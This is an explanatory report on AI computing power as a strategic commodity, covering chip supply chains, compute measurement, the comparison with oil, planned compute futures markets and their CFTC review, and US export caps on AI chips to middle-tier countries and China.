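# AI computing power as a strategic commodity: trade, quotas, reserves and treaties

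## What AI compute is, and how far it resembles oil

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. It is the largest single expense of the leading AI companies, and most of them want more chips than they can get. Governments also care about compute because it is scarce. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and between December 2025 and May 2026 a US under secretary of state, a futures exchange and an AI company each compared compute with oil. People now use that comparison to plan futures contracts, emergency reserves and treaties, but some of these plans would work only if compute behaved like oil in ways that it does not.

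### Chips, data centres and rented capacity

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in an AI model. The best known are the GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, gives a launch price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The field now commonly measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute a single H100 would supply, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million.

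A data centre gives the chips electricity, cooling and fast connections, so that thousands of them can share one job. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. It had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, and its capital costs were $35 billion. By November SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running index of findings.

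Many AI developers own almost none of this hardware. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, and also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Cloud customers never take possession of a chip. They send work to the provider's data centre over a network and get the results back the same way. So one company can own a chip while another uses it from a different country, and a rule that covers the owner, the user or the chip's location may not cover the other two.

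The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings over weeks or months until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, and companies count and bill it in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and training used the rest. In 2024 research and training used the larger share, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs. The same chips can do either kind of work, so an inspector cannot tell which they are doing just by counting them.

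### Measuring compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second. The two are as easy to confuse as litres and litres per minute. The difference matters because some rules limit the size of a job and others limit the speed of the machine.

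The H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the specification used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). At the rated speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years for that run. A cluster of 100,000 would need 29 days at full rated speed, or nearly three months if we assume, for illustration, that the chips sustain a third of it.

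US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from getting a chip under a limit by quoting its speed at a precision where it runs slower. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and as a rough rule halving the length doubles the speed. The H100 performs only about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but 990 × 16 again comes to about 15,800.

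### Who makes the chips and who has them

Several steps in producing AI chips depend on a single company. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips. All but Huawei depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to fabricate them, mostly in Taiwan. Printing the finest circuits onto silicon requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, its most expensive component, which comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

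AI chip output grows only as fast as the slowest part of the supply chain. In late 2025 that was probably memory, and a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because there are so few factories, inspectors enforcing a treaty could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation, and that in the worst case states could halt production. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and sovereignty objections. Huawei complicates this because US controls pushed it into a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

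Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that run the biggest data-centre fleets, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total.

Much of this capacity is used for things other than building frontier models. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI) total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, when the leading chip designers had sold some 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists other uses, including the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see at Google and Meta.

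China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's estimate, which uses customs data to track where chips have ended up since 2022, gives about 10% for China and 72% for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all the compute Chinese users can access, including foreign cloud services and smuggled chips, and puts the share at about an eighth. Negotiators who wanted parity would favour a different estimate from those who wanted to freeze existing shares.

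They also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the computing power that the leading designers had sold up to the end of 2025.

### Compute beside oil

| | Oil | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stock or flow | A stock of barrels | A flow of chip-hours from a stock of chips |
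| Storage | Keeps for decades underground | Chip-hours do not keep at all; idle chips keep, but lose ground to newer ones |
| Ageing | Slow | Leading chips drop out of frontier training after about four years |
| Interchangeability | Grades differ, within well-known standards | Chips with similar arithmetic speed can differ widely at inference |
| Place and power | Tankers and pipelines carry it to the user | Chips need a data centre and a large power supply; results travel by network |
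| Producers | Dozens of countries | One dominant fabricator, one maker of the key machines, three memory firms |
| Does use destroy it? | Yes | No: the chip remains, and the hour passes either way |

The biggest difference between compute and oil is that compute can't be stored. Friedman's *Perps Don’t Work for Compute Derivatives* compares an idle chip-hour to an empty airline seat, which nobody can sell once the plane has flown. A government that sets aside 10,000 barrels of oil a day for 300 days has 3 million barrels to release in a crisis. If it instead leaves 10,000 H100s idle for those 300 days, it still has only 10,000 H100s to use when the crisis begins, and it can't recover the 72 million chip-hours that went unused.

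Governments can store oil and release it in an emergency, but a computing centre can't save up computing work for later use. The US government keeps its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in salt caverns along the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, counts more than 500 million barrels released since 1985. After the war with Iran began in 2026, the government promised another 172 million barrels as part of a 400-million-barrel release coordinated by the International Energy Agency among its members, according to the research group Employ America. By August the reserve had fallen to 289.7 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982.

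There are two partial exceptions. A trained model is in a sense stored compute, because it doesn't have to be trained again, though running it still takes new chip-hours. The second exception is that some jobs can wait. A company can delay an experiment more easily than a paying customer's request, so a government might borrow capacity from research in an emergency. Its reserve would then be a claim on other people's future chip-hours, which is more a legal arrangement than a stockpile.

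The last row of the table matters for embargoes. A country that loses its oil imports eventually uses up its stocks. If it loses access to new chips instead, it can keep using the ones it has for years, but it gradually falls behind rivals that install better ones. A country that rents its compute can lose it the day an embargo begins, because the provider can close its account.

AI chips are not fully interchangeable, which makes quotas hard to write. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the capacity of its older H200, a far wider gap than their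 arithmetic speeds suggest. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but 73% of its agent inference. Per unit of arithmetic, Blackwell chips supplied about 2.7 times as much inference as all other chips. The index's figures come from a model, and in a trial with a real AI system the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput. Still, two states with the same total FLOP per second could have very different capacities for useful work.

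Oil has to travel to the engine that burns it, but a chip can serve a customer on another continent. The chip does have to sit where there is enough electricity, about 1,000 watts for the chip and roughly as much again for the equipment around it. Power has itself become a limit on computing. In August 2026 the governor of Texas temporarily banned new data centres while the state audited those waiting to join its grid, which had requested more than 474 gigawatts, as the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported.

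The supply of compute is more concentrated than that of oil ever was. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on contract design, compares Nvidia's influence on prices with that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, and notes that the price of Nvidia's H100 chip rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. The comparison is fair for pricing power, but Nvidia cannot increase supply on its own, because TSMC and the memory makers determine how much it can ship.

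AI compute resembles electricity more than oil in most respects. Friedman points out in *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order* that electricity, like compute, can't be warehoused, yet wholesale power markets still developed. Chinese planners seem to take a similar view. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes their policy as treating the compute network as strategic infrastructure and aiming to dispatch computing and electricity together.

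### Who makes the comparison, and why

Terry Duffy, chief executive of the exchange operator CME Group, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century" in May 2026, when CME Group (2026) announced futures on chip rental. CME earns fees when people trade. Its partner Silicon Data, which publishes the price indices behind the contracts, is backed by the trading firm DRW, whose founder predicts that compute will become the world's largest commodity. All of them profit if investors come to treat compute as an asset class. For their comparison with oil to work, compute's price has to move enough to worry buyers and sellers, but compute does not have to be storable.

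OpenAI's comparison with oil relies on storage, where the two are least alike. Two weeks after CME's announcement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for "strategic compute" under government control. He cited the Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a precedent but conceded that there are "distinctions". He asked for capacity that is dedicated, secure and "refreshable", which describes a fleet of chips in use and regularly replaced, and hardly resembles a store of crude oil. OpenAI supplies models to the government, so more government chips would mean more places to run its products. Lehane's own example is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran an OpenAI model.

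Among US officials, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, is most closely associated with the comparison. Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes him arguing at the launch of Pax Silica that the last century ran on oil and steel, and that this one runs on compute and the minerals that feed it. Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the AI supply chain. Its declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by September 2026. Helberg wants to tie allied suppliers to Washington and has spoken of an edge so steep that no adversary could match it. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) interprets the real aim as control of AI infrastructure at China's expense. Helberg's use of the analogy is the soundest because it rests on scarcity and on the small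 number of places where the supply can be cut.

Several arrangements treat compute much as states treat oil. Futures would let companies fix the price of chip rental in advance, and CME and two rival exchange operators announced plans for them in 2026. Import caps limit the chips that sellers may ship to a country or company, extending the export controls that the United States already applies. Access caps limit the computing power that a customer may rent, wherever the chips are. Inference quotas would limit how much a company or state may run its models in a given period, perhaps with tradable allowances, as in the emissions-style market that Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes. A strategic compute reserve would give a government capacity to use in an emergency, as in NITRD's federal blueprint, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. A reserve ratio would require operators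 to hold back a fixed share of capacity or a fixed number of days' use, much as International Energy Agency members must keep oil equal to 90 days of net imports, a rule described in National Taxpayers Union's *A Legislative ATM*. Run ceilings, so far only proposed, would limit by treaty the total FLOP used to train one model.

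## How computing power is priced and traded

Companies can trade futures on compute only if they agree on what it costs, but prices in most of the market are private. An AI developer that wants thousands of chips for a year negotiates with a cloud provider, and neither side publishes the rate. Private deals like this appear to account for most of the market's value, according to the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives in the US. The document also cites Federico Bandi's estimate that the chips installed by the end of 2025 provide between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing a year.

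### From private deals to a public price

Customers can rent chips on demand, paying by the hour and leaving at any time. Interruptible capacity costs less because the provider may take it back. Reserved capacity requires a commitment of months or years. Rates for the same chip also vary by provider and region. In CME Group's launch announcement (2026), Carmen Li, chief executive of its partner Silicon Data, said that two companies buying the same capacity could pay wildly different prices without knowing which had the better deal.

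Silicon Data (2026) found in April that long contracts cost about as much as on-demand rental and sometimes more, although one would expect a discount for a long commitment. Buyers were apparently paying to be sure of getting chips. Rents were rising fast that spring. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on an index from Ornn, a competing price publisher.

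A rental index combines many prices into one figure in dollars per GPU-hour, the price of renting one chip for one hour. Silicon Data publishes a daily index for the H100 and another for the B200, from the later Blackwell generation. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, both measure on-demand rates at "neoclouds", specialist firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, and exclude the hyperscalers. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, is cited in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) as saying that the data come from numerous neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a marketplace run by Li, who also runs Silicon Data.

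Anyone who builds a price index for computing power has to decide how to handle sellers that come and go. If three providers charged $2, $3 and $4 an hour, the average would be $3. If the cheapest then sold out and dropped off the list, the average would jump to $3.50 although nobody had raised a price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average designed to resist such jumps. CF Benchmarks (2026) has written rules for stale quotes, outliers and the minimum number of sellers.

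Index makers also measure different prices, so two accurate indexes can give different rents for an H100. Compute Desk (2026) uses private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. S&P Global Energy, which publishes the established Platts commodity prices, now assesses the US rents of four Nvidia chips daily, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. In China, the Shanghai Metals Market (2026) started a composite index in September that converts Nvidia and Huawei chips into H100-equivalents.

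### How the CME contracts would work

CME plans one futures contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and one on its B200 index. Buyer and seller fix an hourly rent now for a future month. When the contract expires, one pays the other the difference between that rent and the index, and no chips change hands. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract's size at 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month (365 × 24 ÷ 12). A one-cent move in the hourly rent changes a contract's value by $7.30. Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months, under the rules of NYMEX, CME's energy and metals exchange.

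Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s next March, and the March contract trades at $2.50 an hour. (Prices in this example are invented.) To protect itself against a price rise, the company buys 1,000 contracts, enough to cover 730,000 GPU-hours. A data-centre owner with 1,000 H100s to let that month is worried that prices will fall, so it sells 1,000 contracts at the same price. In March, the company rents its GPUs and the owner lets its own at the current index price.

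| Index in March | Rent for the month | Payment on the futures | Company's net cost | Owner's net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $2,555,000 | Company receives $730,000; owner pays it | $1,825,000 | $1,825,000 |
| $1.80 | $1,314,000 | Owner receives $511,000; company pays it | $1,825,000 | $1,825,000 |

Both end up at $2.50 per GPU-hour whether the market rises or falls. A non-member would pay about $6,850 in exchange and settlement fees for the 1,000 contracts under CME's fee schedule, less than half a percent of the rent. Cash flow is a bigger worry because futures exchanges collect losses daily, so an owner who sold contracts before a price spike must pay those losses well before the higher rents come in.

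The hedge works this well only if the company's own rent moves with the index. If the company rents H200s in a region where chips are scarce, its rate might reach $4.00 while the index reaches $3.50. It would then pay $2,920,000 in rent, receive $730,000 from the hedge and end up $365,000 worse off than planned. Traders call this mismatch basis risk. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, sees it in the designs of both CME and its main American rivals.

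### The delay in Washington

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get large-scale capacity. CME and Silicon Data announced compute futures on 12 May 2026, and on 11 August they named 5 October as the launch date, subject to regulatory review.

Eight days later the CFTC asked for public comment on compute derivatives. A US exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law or by asking the CFTC for approval. Either way, the law bars contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". Most of the CFTC's questions dealt with the reference price: who supplies the data, who could distort it, and whether the regulator could check it. The law firm Baker Botts noted that no new rules follow directly from the request (*CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*,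 2026). But the comment period ran until 20 October, two weeks past CME's date, and *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not have approval in time. The CFTC had more than 100 responses by the end of October (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

The industry objected to the wait. Wilson called the long comment period a mistake and argued that hedging would lower the cost of capital and help the United States compete with China. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that CME's Terry Duffy asked why his contract needed a long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Duffy has a point about consistency, but lenders and large companies are more likely to rely on a CME price than on Kalshi's, so a faulty CME price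 would do more harm. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, does not seem hostile, since he has said that America cannot win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for compute.

In early December 2026, CME's contracts were still under review. The review period runs until 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), an announcement from Perpetuals.com, which supplies the technology for a rival venue in Cyprus. That venue, PM MTF, had just listed its own compute futures, open only to professional members.

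| Venue | What its contracts track | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CME (NYMEX) | On-demand rents of the H100 and B200, from Silicon Data | Under CFTC review |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Ornn's index of chip rents; separately, NATIVX's COIL index, which adjusts compute for energy use | Planned |
| Architect | Compute costs across several chip makers and models | Planned |
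| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk's rents for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Planned |
| PM MTF | Compute Desk's reserved rents for four Nvidia chips | Open to members |
| Kalshi | Rents of Nvidia chips | Trading |

ICE owns the New York Stock Exchange and began as an electricity exchange. Architect, a much younger firm, bought a company that the CFTC had already designated as an exchange. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* records that Nodal announced its plan on 3 September. Shanghai's city government also has ambitions for compute futures, so the first widely used benchmark may not be American.

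### Does compute behave like a commodity?

Kelly Littlepage, chief executive of the trading firm OneChronos, told Axios that compute fails every test of a commodity because it is not fungible (one unit cannot stand in for another), storable or transportable. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* describes the alternative he is promoting, "combinatorial" auctions, which he is developing with Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel Prize for work on radio spectrum auctions. His point about transport matters little, since customers can send their work to a distant chip. The CFTC shares some of his other doubts, and its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough.

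As a benchmark chip ages, it becomes less interchangeable with the chips buyers want. If CME had launched its H100 futures on schedule, the last contract would have expired in September 2029, seven years after the chip's release. The paper *AI Token Futures Market* warned in March that new chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a 12-month contract that delivered actual hardware might deliver something obsolete. Cash settlement avoids that problem, but the hedge still becomes less effective as the buyer moves to newer chips. AIMultiple found that the median on-demand rent of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For the middle-aged group that includes the H100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of chips on offer changed over those two years, so the figures are rough, but H100 futures would probably have been a poor hedge for a company renting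 Blackwell chips.

An exchange can keep adding contracts for new chips, but this splits trade among them. It can also convert all chips into a common unit, as SMM's index does, or adjust for energy use, as in COIL. The result then depends heavily on the conversion rate, and a rate that suits training may be badly wrong for inference.

Thin public trading is harder to fix. CME's contracts would settle against on-demand rental prices at neoclouds, but the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and large customers usually reserve capacity in advance. The index might therefore swing with a small part of the market while the rates in long contracts barely move. Compute Desk's index avoids this by using the large private deals, but outsiders cannot easily check that data. The CFTC asked whether it should allow trading on a price computed from data it may be unable to observe or verify.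 Ty Greenberg of the compliance company Caffrey.AI notes that nobody has to report compute deals, so there is no public record to build an index from.

A thin index is also easier to manipulate. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 H100 contracts and also runs a neocloud that rents out 500 H100s on demand (the figures are invented). Each ten-cent rise in the index earns the trader $730,000. The neocloud could raise its posted rate on the days that determine the settlement price. Even if every customer left, it would lose only $30,000 a day in rent at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The scheme fails if the index covers too many sellers for one of them to move it, and position limits would reduce the profit. The CFTC asked whether exchanges should also have to share information with every provider whose prices enter an index.

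Wilson says that Silicon Data's indexes are robust and hard to manipulate, but DRW has invested in Silicon Data, and he co-founded the marketplace that supplies some of its data. CME's venture arm also invested in Silicon Data in August, so the exchange has a stake in the company whose figures would settle its contracts. These ties do not show that the indexes are wrong, but the CFTC has good reason to want independent evidence.

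Storage usually ties a commodity's price today to its price for delivery next year. If oil for delivery in a year costs much more than oil now, a trader can buy a cargo, store it and sell a futures contract at a near-certain profit. Such trades keep the gap close to the cost of storage and interest. Chip-hours can't be stored, so this trade is impossible. According to a working paper described by Chmiel, compute futures will instead reflect expected rent plus a risk premium. Long rental agreements may put only an upper limit on the price, presumably because a buyer who finds futures too expensive can sign a lease instead. A three-year H100 futures price would therefore be mainly a forecast, with little to correct it if the forecast is poor.

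A futures market in compute could still work, and the CFTC cites electricity as a precedent. But electricity traders have public wholesale prices to settle against, and compute has nothing comparable yet. Futures on one named chip could already serve as a modest hedge for companies that rent that chip on similar terms, but their price would be a weak guide to the price of compute in general.

### What futures can't do for a state

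Even a perfect index would not solve a government's main problem, because a cash-settled contract pays money and delivers no computing power. *TokenBank* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for AI services, likewise describes forwards on model use as exchanging a payment "rather than deliver inference capacity".

A ministry that expects to need 10,000 H100s for six months might buy 60,000 futures contracts at $2.50 an hour. If a crisis then doubled the rent to $5.00, the ministry would collect $109.5 million, half of its new rental bill. If providers had no free chips, or an export rule barred them from serving that country, the ministry would have the money but no compute. Other buyers with futures would also have received payments and would be bidding for the same chips.

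Futures could help a state in slower ways. Officials might get some warning of a shortage from futures prices for the next 36 months, though those prices are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them. Owners who use futures to lock in their rents are also safer borrowers, so lenders might finance more data centres, but chip factories and power grids would limit how quickly this added capacity.

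Physical delivery would come closer to what a government needs, but the CFTC expects most compute derivatives to begin with cash settlement because delivery is hard to organise. Architect has an arrangement with Compute Desk for exchange-for-physical trades, in which two parties privately swap a futures position for actual capacity. Such a swap still needs a seller who has spare chips, is willing to give them up during a shortage and is legally free to serve the buyer.

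## How the United States rations chips and rented capacity abroad

The US Commerce Department often decides whether a seller may serve a foreign buyer. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. Since January 2025, BIS has issued three rules that set numerical limits on how much compute foreigners may buy or rent. All three use total processing performance (TPP), and one H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

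| | AI Diffusion Rule | H200 rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | January 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| What BIS counts | Chips exported to a country | Chips of one model exported to China and Macau | Capacity rented to companies from restricted countries |
| Limit | 790 million TPP per middle-tier country through 2027 | Half the TPP of that model shipped to US customers | 12 million TPP without a licence |
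| Rough size | 50,000 H100s | 850,000 H200s | 750 H100s |
| Early December 2026 | Rescinded; BIS never enforced it | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | In force |

### A cap for each middle-tier country

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. Until then, US controls had mostly aimed to keep advanced chips away from China and other adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the new rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and divided countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could still buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing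 near-ban. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap on the chips they could import.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000.

The per-country cap was a fourteenth of the capacity at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Because BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, it would have covered fewer chips as they got faster. It would have allowed about 22,000 of Google's TPUv7s, for example. India had the same cap as Iceland, but a government could double its allocation by aligning its policies with Washington's.

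Buyers of small quantities, up to about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. Companies that wanted much more could apply to become "validated end users" by meeting requirements on cybersecurity, personnel and ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an approved company would get its own allocation, separate from its host country's. The 50,000 limit therefore applied only to companies without this status, and a country with several approved operators could have held far more. BIS wanted the low default to push buyers into accepting its security conditions.

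BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, so limits on large shipments would keep those clusters in places where theft and diversion were less likely. It put no new restriction on using finished models over a network, so a company in Kenya could have used the best American models.

The caps were supposed to allow any model short of the frontier, but they may have been loose enough to allow a frontier model too. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months on 50,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed. A middle-tier country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have matched the largest run known in mid-2026. But it would have had no chips left for experiments, and the cap would have become more restrictive as training runs grew.

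Buyers could also have split their orders. Thirty companies importing 1,700 H100s each would have brought in 51,000, in effect a second national allocation, unless BIS linked the notices that exporters had to file. Renting was another way around the cap. BIS had partly anticipated this by requiring chip owners in allied countries to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough capacity to train a frontier model.

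Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the company calling it "unprecedented and misguided" and arguing that it would squander America's technological lead without improving security. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had said when announcing the rule that it would keep the technology from adversaries while the United States went on sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but some practical objections to the rule were strong. The list of allies included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland, Austria and Portugal. A large shipment of chips from Germany to Poland would have needed permission from Washington, although the EU has no internal customs borders. A country facing a cap through 2027 also had a reason to look for other suppliers, even if Huawei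 then had few chips to spare.

Later events support part of the defence. By 2026, US officials were worried about data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. A cap of 50,000 H100s would have slowed that business's growth, at least among operators without BIS approval.

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS had already built a public dashboard to track each country's use of its allocation when it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The caps never stopped a shipment, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

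### A ratio for China

The second rule loosened an existing ban. The United States had barred sales of Nvidia's H200 to China until December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow them. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and by late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the Bureau (BIS) review such exports case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a manufacturer cannot design a new one to fit the limits.

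The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) caps the total processing performance (TPP) of a given chip's exports to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS counts US shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application, so Chinese buyers could receive within a few months up to half as many H200s as Americans had bought in almost two years. The far larger US purchases of newer Blackwell chips do not raise the ceiling for the H200.

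CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked out the ceiling as follows:

2,000,000 H200s sold × 85% to US customers × 50% = 850,000.

CNAS estimated the first input from Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million chips in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It estimated the second from the locations of the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025, because Nvidia does not publish H200 sales by country. If only 70% of the chips had gone to US customers, the ceiling would be 700,000. Including AMD's MI325X, the other chip the policy seems designed for, brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

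A full quota would have nearly doubled the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's broader estimate of China's share, it would have increased China's compute by more than two-fifths.

The ceiling can also rise. CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) predicted it would rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. BIS could raise the ceiling much further, to a total that CNAS put at 2.3 million H200-equivalents, by approving every chip that meets the performance limits, including the H100.

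Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, that no military user will have access to the chips, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from every shipment. BIS can check the laboratory's results but would struggle to verify the rest. CNAS doubts that anyone could honestly certify that no factory capacity will be diverted, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with the same process, and its chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. IAPS points out that BIS cannot see chip factories' order books, and that a threat to stop future sales means little to a Chinese company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips. The threat would work better if chips arrived in small batches, as they later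 did, though BIS had not planned this.

Trump added a 25% charge by a separate proclamation. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia brings them to the United States for the laboratory test, pays the tariff, then ships them to China. IAPS thinks courts might reject the arrangement, but the companies with the most reason to sue also benefit from the sales. IAPS estimates that the charge would raise at most $6.75 billion, based on sales of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. Paying the charge does not entitle a company to more chips than the ratio allows.

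### How many H200s reached China

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia H200 chips than Washington or Beijing would let them have. They had ordered over two million by late January, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Beijing had by then approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, but it then held the orders back.

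By May, Washington had licensed about ten buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives a limit of 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 altogether. Reports in August said each buyer could get up to 100,000, which would allow a total of a million and exceed CNAS's ceiling. Lenovo and Foxconn, two of the ten, act as distributors, so some of the allowances may cover the same chips.

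In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Together, these deliveries were about 5% of the number Beijing had approved in January.

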